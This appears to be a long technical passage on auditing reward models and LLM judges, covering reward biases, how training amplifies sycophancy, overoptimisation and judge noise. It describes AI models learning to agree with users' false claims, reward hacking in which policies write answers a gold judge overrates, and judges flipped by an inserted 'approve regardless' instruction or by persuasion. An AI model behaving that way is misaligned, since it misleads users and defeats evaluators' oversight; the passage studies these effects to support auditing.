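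Plausible explanations of a reward model's scores are also often wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain why one answer scored higher than another. They then added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the explanations correctly predicted both changes in reward. Training smaller models on the results of such tests raised the rate to 38–48%. An auditor should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis until tests on edited answers confirm it.

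An automated search can also miss biases. In tests where Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, the proposal step found them most reliably when the feature appeared in some sampled answers but not in others. This step is unlikely to propose a feature that no sampled answer contains, although later variations may reach it, as they did with triple spacing.

### What benchmark accuracy reveals

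RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model scores the better answer above worse ones, in areas such as maths, factuality and safety. High accuracy is evidence that a reward model can usually recognise a good answer, but it is a poor measure of particular biases. The leading model on this benchmark still rewarded triple spacing and agreement with users who were wrong. When Fein and colleagues applied their length correction, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and with the uncertainty correction it stayed at 70.1%.

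A bias can be hard to see in a reward model's average accuracy when few test pairs expose it. Suppose the better answer has the less attractive style in 5% of pairs. A reward model that gets 23% of these pairs and 72% of the others right scores about 70% overall. An equally capable model without the bias would score 72%, and the totals wouldn't show why the first model did worse.

A reward model could also gain accuracy on the benchmark by using superficial cues, without judging the content. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that apologetic refusals strongly predict the label in the safety subset, and that rejected answers in another subset are often long and formatted.

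Benchmarks that set style against quality are more useful for finding bias. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Arena-StyleConflict, built from human votes. Four of the five reward models tested chose the answer people preferred in only 20–36% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The fifth scored 51%. A score far below chance suggests that a reward model relies on style, but edited pairs are still needed to identify which feature is responsible.

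### How audits mislead

Edited pairs often change more than one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the longer answer also adds technical terms and new details about exercise. In their appendix, the instruction for removing agreeable language appears where the one for removing structure should be. This may be a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure. Using several rewriters helps expose such problems. An auditor can also request a rewrite that leaves the feature alone and measure how much the reward still changes.

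Human labels can share the reward model's bias. In the same study, the reward models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. People also favoured it, and the conflict rate was only about 13%. Lists may have improved those answers, or the models and people may both have mistaken tidy formatting for quality. Comparing the models' preferences with people's cannot show which explanation is right, but checking them against known correct answers can, where such answers exist. An LLM judge used in place of people may share the bias too.

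An audit's prompts and answers may also differ from what the trained policy writes. Some biases may never matter because the policy hardly ever produces the feature involved. For instance, none of the sampled answers in the study by Wang and colleagues had triple spacing. Other biases may appear only in answers that training makes more common, which is one reason repeating the audit cannot prove that a correction worked.

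### What an audit report should state

- The exact version of the reward model, with its base model and preference data if known.
- The definition of each feature, the rewriting instructions and some complete example pairs.
- The source and number of prompts, with separate results for each topic.
- The rewriters, the share of edits that failed a check for unwanted changes, and separate results for each rewriter.
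- The standard of comparison. If people supplied it, the report should say who they were, how many judged each pair and how often they agreed.
- How often the reward model and the people each chose the answer with the feature, with the uncertainty in both rates, which is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 pairs.
- The average difference in reward, and how often the reference policy already produces the feature. Both are necessary for predicting what training will do.
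- The number of features tested, including those that showed no bias, and which findings held up on new prompts.

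## Calculating how much training amplifies a reward bias

Suppose an audit finds that agreeing with a user adds half a point to an answer's reward. With that same bonus, the trained policy could agree slightly more often or almost always. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for calculating the increase from the reference policy's answers, their rewards and the strength of the optimisation. The versions below replace their $\beta$ with $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ still means strong optimisation.

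### The covariance formula

Let $g(x,y)$ be any feature of an answer that an auditor can measure. For sycophancy, $g$ is 1 when the answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 when it doesn't. In its ideal form, training multiplies each answer's reference probability by a weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, and divides by the average weight $Z(x)$. The average of $g$ after training is therefore a weighted average over the reference policy's answers:

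$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Subtracting the average before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

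The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. Training then makes the feature more common.

Training can make a feature more common even if the reward model doesn't favour it. In the earlier example of a reward model that scored only correctness, long answers earned more on average because more of them were correct. With $\beta = 1$, training on that reward raises the share of long answers from 50% to 59%. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that when a model's better answers also tended to be biased, the bias grew even under reward models that did not favour it.

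An auditor needs unedited answers as well as edited pairs, because the covariance between a feature and the reward across the reference policy's unedited answers predicts whether training will make that feature more common.

### A yes-or-no behaviour

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula needs only three numbers. Let $p$ be the reference policy's rate of agreement with false claims, $m_1$ the average weight of its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average weight of its correcting answers. The rate after training is

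$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

Suppose a model wrongly agrees 30% of the time before training, agreement earns 0.5 extra reward, and rewards otherwise vary in the same way in both groups of answers. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is then $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$ this is about 7.4, so training raises the odds of wrong agreement from 0.43 to 3.2 and the rate from 30% to 76%. The table also shows the effect of the same bias on models that start with fewer errors.

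| Rate before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it almost disappears when the reference policy is confident. In the first row, this holds only for mild optimisation. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a model that wrongly agreed in one out of a hundred answers before training ends up doing so most of the time.

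Small biases among raters can grow in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect optimisation to amplify the shift they attribute to rater strain. In the earlier example, strain changed a 50–50 split to 53–47 and produced a reward gap of 0.12. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the supportive answer 77% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

### When the average reward misleads

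When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

The last expression applies to yes-or-no behaviours, where $\Delta$ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. For the 30% model, this approximation gives 40.5% at $\beta = 1$, close to the exact 41.4%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 135%, which is impossible.

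Under strong optimisation, the average reward gap can wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls, because the exponential weights favour the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, 95% of agreeing answers earn 0, and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, earn 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.85 points lower on average. If 30% of answers agree before training, training lowers that share to 24% at $\beta = 1$, but raises it to 55% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.25$. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, where a few outstanding corrections reverse an increase in agreement.

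Unequal noise has a similar effect. If rewards in a group are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average weight is $\exp(\mu/\beta + s^2/2\beta^2)$, so a larger spread raises it. If both groups have the same mean but the standard deviation is 0.5 for agreeing answers and 0.3 for corrections, agreement rises from 30% to 61% at $\beta = 0.25$. An auditor should therefore keep all the scores, not just the two averages.

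The auditor can estimate $p$, $m_1$ and $m_0$ by sampling answers from the reference policy, labelling each for agreement and scoring it. This works poorly under strong optimisation because a few answers dominate the averages. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand sampled answers are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones at $\beta = 1$ and 18 at $\beta = 0.5$.

### Reward noise that does not cancel

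Errors with no consistent direction also change behaviour. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 for agreement on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other half, depending on irrelevant details of wording. An audit that averaged over all prompts would find no bias. But at $\beta = 0.25$, the 30% model agrees 76% of the time on the first half and 5% on the second. Its average agreement rate is 41%, the same as with a consistent bias of 0.5 at $\beta = 1$.

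The errors cancel in the average reward but still raise the average rate, because a rate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. From a starting rate of 50%, the two halves would move to 88% and 12%, leaving the average unchanged. From 70%, the average would fall to 59%.

The verdicts also become inconsistent across rewordings, because rewording a question may move it from one half of the prompts to the other and change the judgement. Repeating the same question would not reveal the problem. Two runs on one prompt give the same verdict 58% of the time before training and 77% of the time on average after it, so the model looks more reliable. To find such errors before training, an auditor needs the reward gap for each prompt, or at least its spread across prompts.

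### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem, which is exact as long as no two answers tie. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. To win, an answer has to beat $N-1$ others, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ draws. Its weight is therefore $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

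Only the order of the rewards matters here. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, one agreeing answer among the $N$ is enough, so the 30% model's rate becomes $1 - 0.7^N$, or 76% with four answers. If scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 and agreement adds 0.5, the two groups' scores overlap, and the rate is 41% with four answers and 50% with 16. In the ideal formula for training, this variation does not affect the rate if it is the same in both groups.

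### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also worked out what kind of bias among raters produces a positive average gap $\Delta$. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer $y_1$ agrees with the user and the other, $y_0$, corrects them. If $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the bias statistic for a prompt is the average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

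If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has enough data and flexibility to fit their preferences, $B(x)$ equals the average reward gap.

$B$ may not be positive even if raters favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, and agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, so their weighted average, $B$, is −0.09.

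A negative $B$ gives little protection, however, because it predicts the direction of change only under weak optimisation. With the same answers and $\beta = 1$, the covariance formula gives a rise in the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 37%. This happens because the model soon stops producing the fawning answers during training, and the ordinary agreeing ones still outscore the corrections.

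The statistic is also less reliable when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers where $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They prove that the gap is still positive whenever $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs. All true and predicted probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 3 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the guarantee requires $B$ to exceed 0.33, which corresponds to a 58–42 split.

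They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the user who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a user with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. A developer could test this by having both the user and an independent rater judge the same pairs of answers.

### Tests of the predicted direction

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user had either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

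The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user had challenged the first answer.

The team then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. After PPO training, that model also agreed more often across all prompts. The PPO result is harder to interpret because corrections scored higher on most prompts. The gaps that favoured agreement may have been larger, or the PPO run may have used a reward with different biases.

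These experiments test the direction of the change, not its size. The gaps may also partly reflect style, because an instruction to support the user can make an answer warmer or more assertive as well as more agreeable. To predict an actual rate, an auditor would need answers the reference policy writes without special instructions.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

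$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

They prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. In the 30% example, the penalty is 0.5 at every $\beta$, and the rate stays at 30%. The penalty does not remove the errors the model made before training.

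In general, the right penalty depends on how strong the optimisation is. For the charming answers above, it is 0 at $\beta = 1$, 0.53 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.25 at $\beta = 0.25$. Calculating it separately for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim. This controls only the average rate of agreement. In the example with random errors of plus or minus 0.5, a shared penalty of 0.21 brings the average back from 41% to 30%, but the model still agrees 58% of the time on half of the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half.

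The method needs a detector for agreement and a way to identify false claims, so that it doesn't penalise agreement with users who are right. If the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps those that endorse the claim through selective framing, those answers keep their extra half point and training shifts towards them.

| Agreement after training | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
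|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76% | 98% |
| Penalty of 0.5, detector misses a fifth | 49% | 93% |
| Penalty of 0.5, perfect detector | 30% | 30% |

Under strong optimisation, the imperfect detector prevents almost none of the increase. It also makes the remaining agreement harder to notice, because the detector misses most of it. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

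### Prompts that share parameters

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the consequences in a tiny transformer that multiplied single-digit numbers. For each of 64 prompts, a program rewarded the right answer and one particular wrong answer equally. The formula predicts that wrong answers keep their initial share of the rewarded answers, about 13%.

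When the program rewarded each wrong answer on only one prompt, the share fell to 2.5%. When it rewarded the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts, the share averaged 16%, though results varied widely and five of the ten runs ended below 13%. Rewarding an answer on one prompt makes it more likely on other prompts too, while rejecting it on any prompt makes it less likely. The pattern disappeared when each prompt had its own parameters. A higher learning rate made the widely rewarded error much more common.

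By the same reasoning, a bias towards agreement that affects nearly every prompt could grow faster than the formula predicts. Random errors that point in opposite directions on similar prompts might partly cancel. Both predictions are guesses, because the experiment used neither a learned reward nor a large language model.

### Overoptimisation

The feature $g$ can also be the true quality of an answer. Shapira and colleagues show that a small increase in $1/\beta$ changes the average of $g$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r)$, the covariance between quality and reward under the current policy. Average quality therefore stops improving when better answers no longer tend to get higher rewards. Beyond that point the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

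Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this carefully in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

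The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and the first peaks at $d = a/2b$. The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

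The paper also separates the effects of noise and systematic error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Such noise makes the gold score rise less but never makes it fall. A fall must have another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or answers unlike the reward model's training data. Because the gold model supplied every label, the curves don't reflect any bias in human raters.

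In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Some recent recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). With $\beta = 0$, the covariance formula predicts that the policy will give only the highest-scoring answers, but training normally stops before that happens. An auditor can instead measure the trained policy's KL divergence and use the $\beta$ that would give the same value, though this is an approximation.

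Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-N selection on school maths problems, where the correct answers are known. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, and found that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

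Collecting new feedback during training can reduce overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimisation tended to decrease as they retrained the reward model over successive rounds.

A rising gold score is weaker evidence of quality than it was in 2022. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. When policies were trained against judges that scored answers directly, the gold score fell as before, and a KL penalty did not help. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high, partly because the policies had learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated.

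The 2022 curves did not show how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on $M$ comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, the score improves slowly with more data. If the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

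Their theory implies that the KL limit should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify a limit about 2.3 higher. A developer still has to find the limit for the first dataset by checking optimised answers against an outside standard, because the theory does not give it.

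## Measuring how much a deployed judge varies when nothing changes

A deployed judge can give different verdicts on the same case even when nobody has changed the model or the instructions. An auditor has to measure this variation, called the noise floor, before attributing any difference between two releases to drift.

Suppose a school uses an AI grader to pass or fail essays, and 5% of its verdicts change when the school runs it again on the same essays. After an update, the grader re-marks 100 old essays. About five verdicts will change even if the update had no effect. Nine or fewer changes are within the normal range, since chance alone produces ten or more only about 3% of the time. A school that had never measured the 5% might mistake nine changed verdicts for drift.

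The number of changed verdicts that is unremarkable depends on the judge and the number of cases. If 10% of verdicts change on a repeat run, up to 15 changes in 100 cases are unremarkable. If only 0.13% change, two changes in 100 would be suspicious. With 1,000 cases and a rate of 5%, the limit is about 62 changes, or 6.2%, so a larger set can reveal a smaller drift.

### Testing one change at a time

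The auditor takes a fixed set of cases, keeps the settings of the deployed judge and runs four tests:

- Repeat the identical call. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five runs per case, with caching switched off so that the provider cannot return a stored verdict.
- Swap the order of the answers, if the judge compares two.
- Paraphrase the instructions without changing the criteria. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests six to ten versions and asks two experts to confirm that they are equivalent.
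- Change details that should not matter, such as a student's name or an account of personal hardship.

Each test needs its own result, because a judge can pass one and fail another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency between repeat runs. But when given every pair of answers in both orders, Gemini favoured one position by about 62 to 38 and Qwen by 69 to 31. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests, even though each majority came from 20 runs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that irrelevant cues about prestige shifted verdicts in one direction, and that the shift was too large and systematic to treat as random noise.

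The last three tests also pick up run-to-run noise, which the auditor has to subtract. For a pass-or-fail verdict, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be an essay's chances of passing under two wordings. Then

$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{disagreement between wordings}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}_{\text{average disagreement within a wording}} \;=\; (p_1-p_2)^2$$

If 12% of verdicts differ between wordings and 5% differ between repeats of the same wording, the wording accounts for the other 7 percentage points. The new wording might, for example, have reversed the verdict on 7% of the essays.

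The auditor should also count the changes in each direction. If a hardship story changes twelve verdicts, it adds noise when six change each way and introduces a bias when all twelve change from fail to pass.

### Flip rates

Ayyagari defines the flip rate of a case as the share of pairs of runs that disagree about it. With $R$ runs,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of runs that disagree}}{R(R-1)/2}$$

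If an essay passes in seven runs out of ten and fails in three, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so its flip rate is 47%. The judge's flip rate is the average over all cases. It estimates the share of verdicts that will change in one repeat run, which is needed for the calculation with 100 essays.

Most cases usually have a flip rate of zero, so the average understates how unstable the others are. The conditional flip rate averages only the cases where the verdict changed at least once. Multiplying it by the share of such cases gives the overall flip rate. If the verdict changes at least once in 12.5% of cases and the conditional flip rate is 40%, the overall rate is 5%.

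These figures can make the earlier test more precise. Suppose the school knows that 12 of its 100 essays each have a flip rate of 40%, and that the judgements of the other 88 have never changed. It should still expect about five changes after an update that does nothing, but nine or more would now happen only 1.5% of the time. A changed judgement on one of the 88 would also deserve a closer look.

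Published flip rates are not always comparable. Yagubyan measures the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, so the essay with seven passes and three fails would score 30% instead of 47%. Two OpenAI judges averaged 13.6% on this measure, which means two runs would disagree about 14–24% of the time, depending on how the verdicts split. Yagubyan also changed the order of the answers between runs, which may have caused some of these flips.

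### Weighted kappa and dependability

A flip rate suits verdicts but not marks, because it treats a change from 600 to 620 the same as a change from 600 to 900. Weighted kappa takes the size of the change into account. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the marks that essay $i$ receives in two runs, the usual version with squared differences is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (a_i - b_i)^2 \text{ over all essays}}{\text{average of } (a_i - b_j)^2 \text{ over all pairs } i, j}$$

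The denominator is the squared difference expected if the marks were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means that the two runs gave identical marks, and 0 means that they agreed no better than random pairing would.

Suppose marks on a six-point scale have the same average in both runs and a standard deviation of 1. Pairing marks at random then gives an average squared difference of 2. If the actual average squared difference between the runs is 0.2, kappa is 0.90. If the essays are more alike and the standard deviation is only 0.5, the same differences between runs give a kappa of 0.60, even though the judge is just as consistent.

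Dependability measures how much of the variation in marks comes from the cases and how much from the way the auditor ran the judge. It belongs to generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits error by source. For one judge, with $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of each,

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}}/n_w + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}/(n_w n_r)}$$

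Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source. The wording term covers both shifts in severity and changes in which essays score higher. Kishore demonstrates the method on 7,200 simulated ratings by three models. For a single fixed model, Kishore estimates variances of 1.243 for cases, 0.186 for wording and 0.108 for runs.

| Design | Dependability |
|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 0.81 |
| One wording, five runs | 0.86 |
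| One wording, unlimited runs | 0.87 |
| Five wordings, one run each | 0.95 |

Testing five wordings once each takes no more judge calls than repeating one wording five times, and it reduces the error much further, though the benefit may differ for a real judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated the safety of chatbot answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Wording had almost no effect common to all judges, but it affected each judge differently, and those differences accounted for another 12.4%. Someone auditing one of those judges would therefore still need to test several wordings.

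Averaging runs does not reduce bias, and bias can even raise the dependability coefficient. Kishore simulated judges that preferred long answers, and the coefficient included the resulting differences as real differences between cases.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much such coefficients depend on the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the items wrong. A common coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the cases next to any coefficient. Comparing coefficients from two sets of essays gives only weak evidence of which judge is steadier.

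### Ten runs at temperature zero

Many developers try to remove noise by fixing the judge to one version and setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Ayyagari tested whether this works by having four judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, on 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times with the same answers, so any change in its verdicts could come only from the judge.

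| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini, the study's principal judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on about one comparison in eight. Its conditional flip rate on those comparisons was about 40%, and the other judges' rates were similar, at 34–40%. The judges therefore differed mainly in how often their verdicts were inconsistent, and much less in how evenly those inconsistent verdicts split.

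The rankings of the ten models mostly stayed the same between runs. No model's overall win or loss against the reference changed, and each judge always put the same model first. Gemini also kept the same top three and top five. The noisier judges' rankings varied more below first place, and Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Each ranking combines hundreds of verdicts, so most of the noise averages out, but this doesn't happen when a judge marks a student's essay only once.

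The noise floor also depends on the task. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. The pilot compared two Gemini models and let the judge write its verdict as free text, while the main study used an older GPT-4 model as the reference on Arena-Hard and enforced a fixed format. Either difference might explain the gap, so an auditor should measure the noise floor on the kind of cases the deployed judge handles, in the same format.

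Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the share of non-majority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But as Messing points out, it also hides uncertainty. A judge that leans only slightly towards a pass will give a pass almost every time, and the auditor won't see how close the decision was. Running the same cases at a higher temperature can reveal these close calls.

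### Why identical calls give different verdicts

Ayyagari measured the effect of this noise but could not isolate its causes, because outside users cannot see how a provider runs its models. The main suspected cause is the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that process many users' requests at once. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on how many requests a server handles together. Some models also send each piece of text through only part of their network, and other users' requests may affect which part. A provider may also send repeat calls to different kinds of hardware. Any of these differences could change a close verdict.

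None of these suspected causes involves the reward model, so an auditor should not attribute changes between identical calls to reward training. Training could still affect how many cases are close enough for the verdict to change, but the study did not test this.

The differences between judges may also partly reflect how the test was run. All four ran on one Google cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not switch off caching, so the platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of new ones. The true flip rates may therefore be higher than those measured, and Haiku may look steadier than it is if the platform returned more stored verdicts for it. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, which could have made it more or less stable.

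### Steady under emotional appeals

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no sign that a moving story sways a model's decisions when clear rules govern them, even though reward training can teach a model to please users. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with one correct decision. In one case, a loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the model should refuse the loan.

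Each case came in three forms. One added an emotional story, such as the applicant's fear of losing their home. Another added a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. The third changed a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, to check that the model changed its decision when it should. With three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles, there were 162 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

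The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to +1.4). Cohen's $h$, a measure of the difference between two proportions, was 0.003. Comparable effects in earlier studies of people ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, though nobody gave these nine cases to people. The models responded correctly to 82% of the changes in relevant facts, so they were not simply rigid.

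Decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 2.9% of matched pairs. Of these changes, 45% favoured the applicant and 55% went against them. Chun and Elkins interpret the changes as leftover randomness. Comparing the 2.9% with how often decisions differ between two runs of the same neutral version would test this directly.

The result held for models trained in different ways, including RLHF, Anthropic's method based on AI feedback, and the methods of two Chinese developers. This is good evidence that a bias towards pleasing users in conversation need not carry over to rule-based decisions. It does not show whether preference training helped or harmed, because all eight models had some form of it. The one model tested without instruction training failed to follow the required format in 68% of its answers.

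The evidence is weaker where the rules leave room for judgement. In three ambiguous cases, the stories raised approval by an average of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. In one of these, the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress". Approval rose by 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9. Marking an essay is more like judging a student's progress than checking a credit score.

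Chun and Elkins also exclude from their claim several kinds of instability they did not set out to test: agreement with a user's opinion, the effects of formatting or order, and long conversations in which a user keeps arguing. When they inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 34% to 85%.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how often nine models changed their verdicts when users argued with them. The models judged matters such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI. On average, each changed 2–9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the call, added a random string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Scripted objections changed 25–71% of verdicts, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62–91%. Where the correct answer was known, verdicts that changed under pressure usually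 got worse. The researchers had selected cases that judges were likely to find uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

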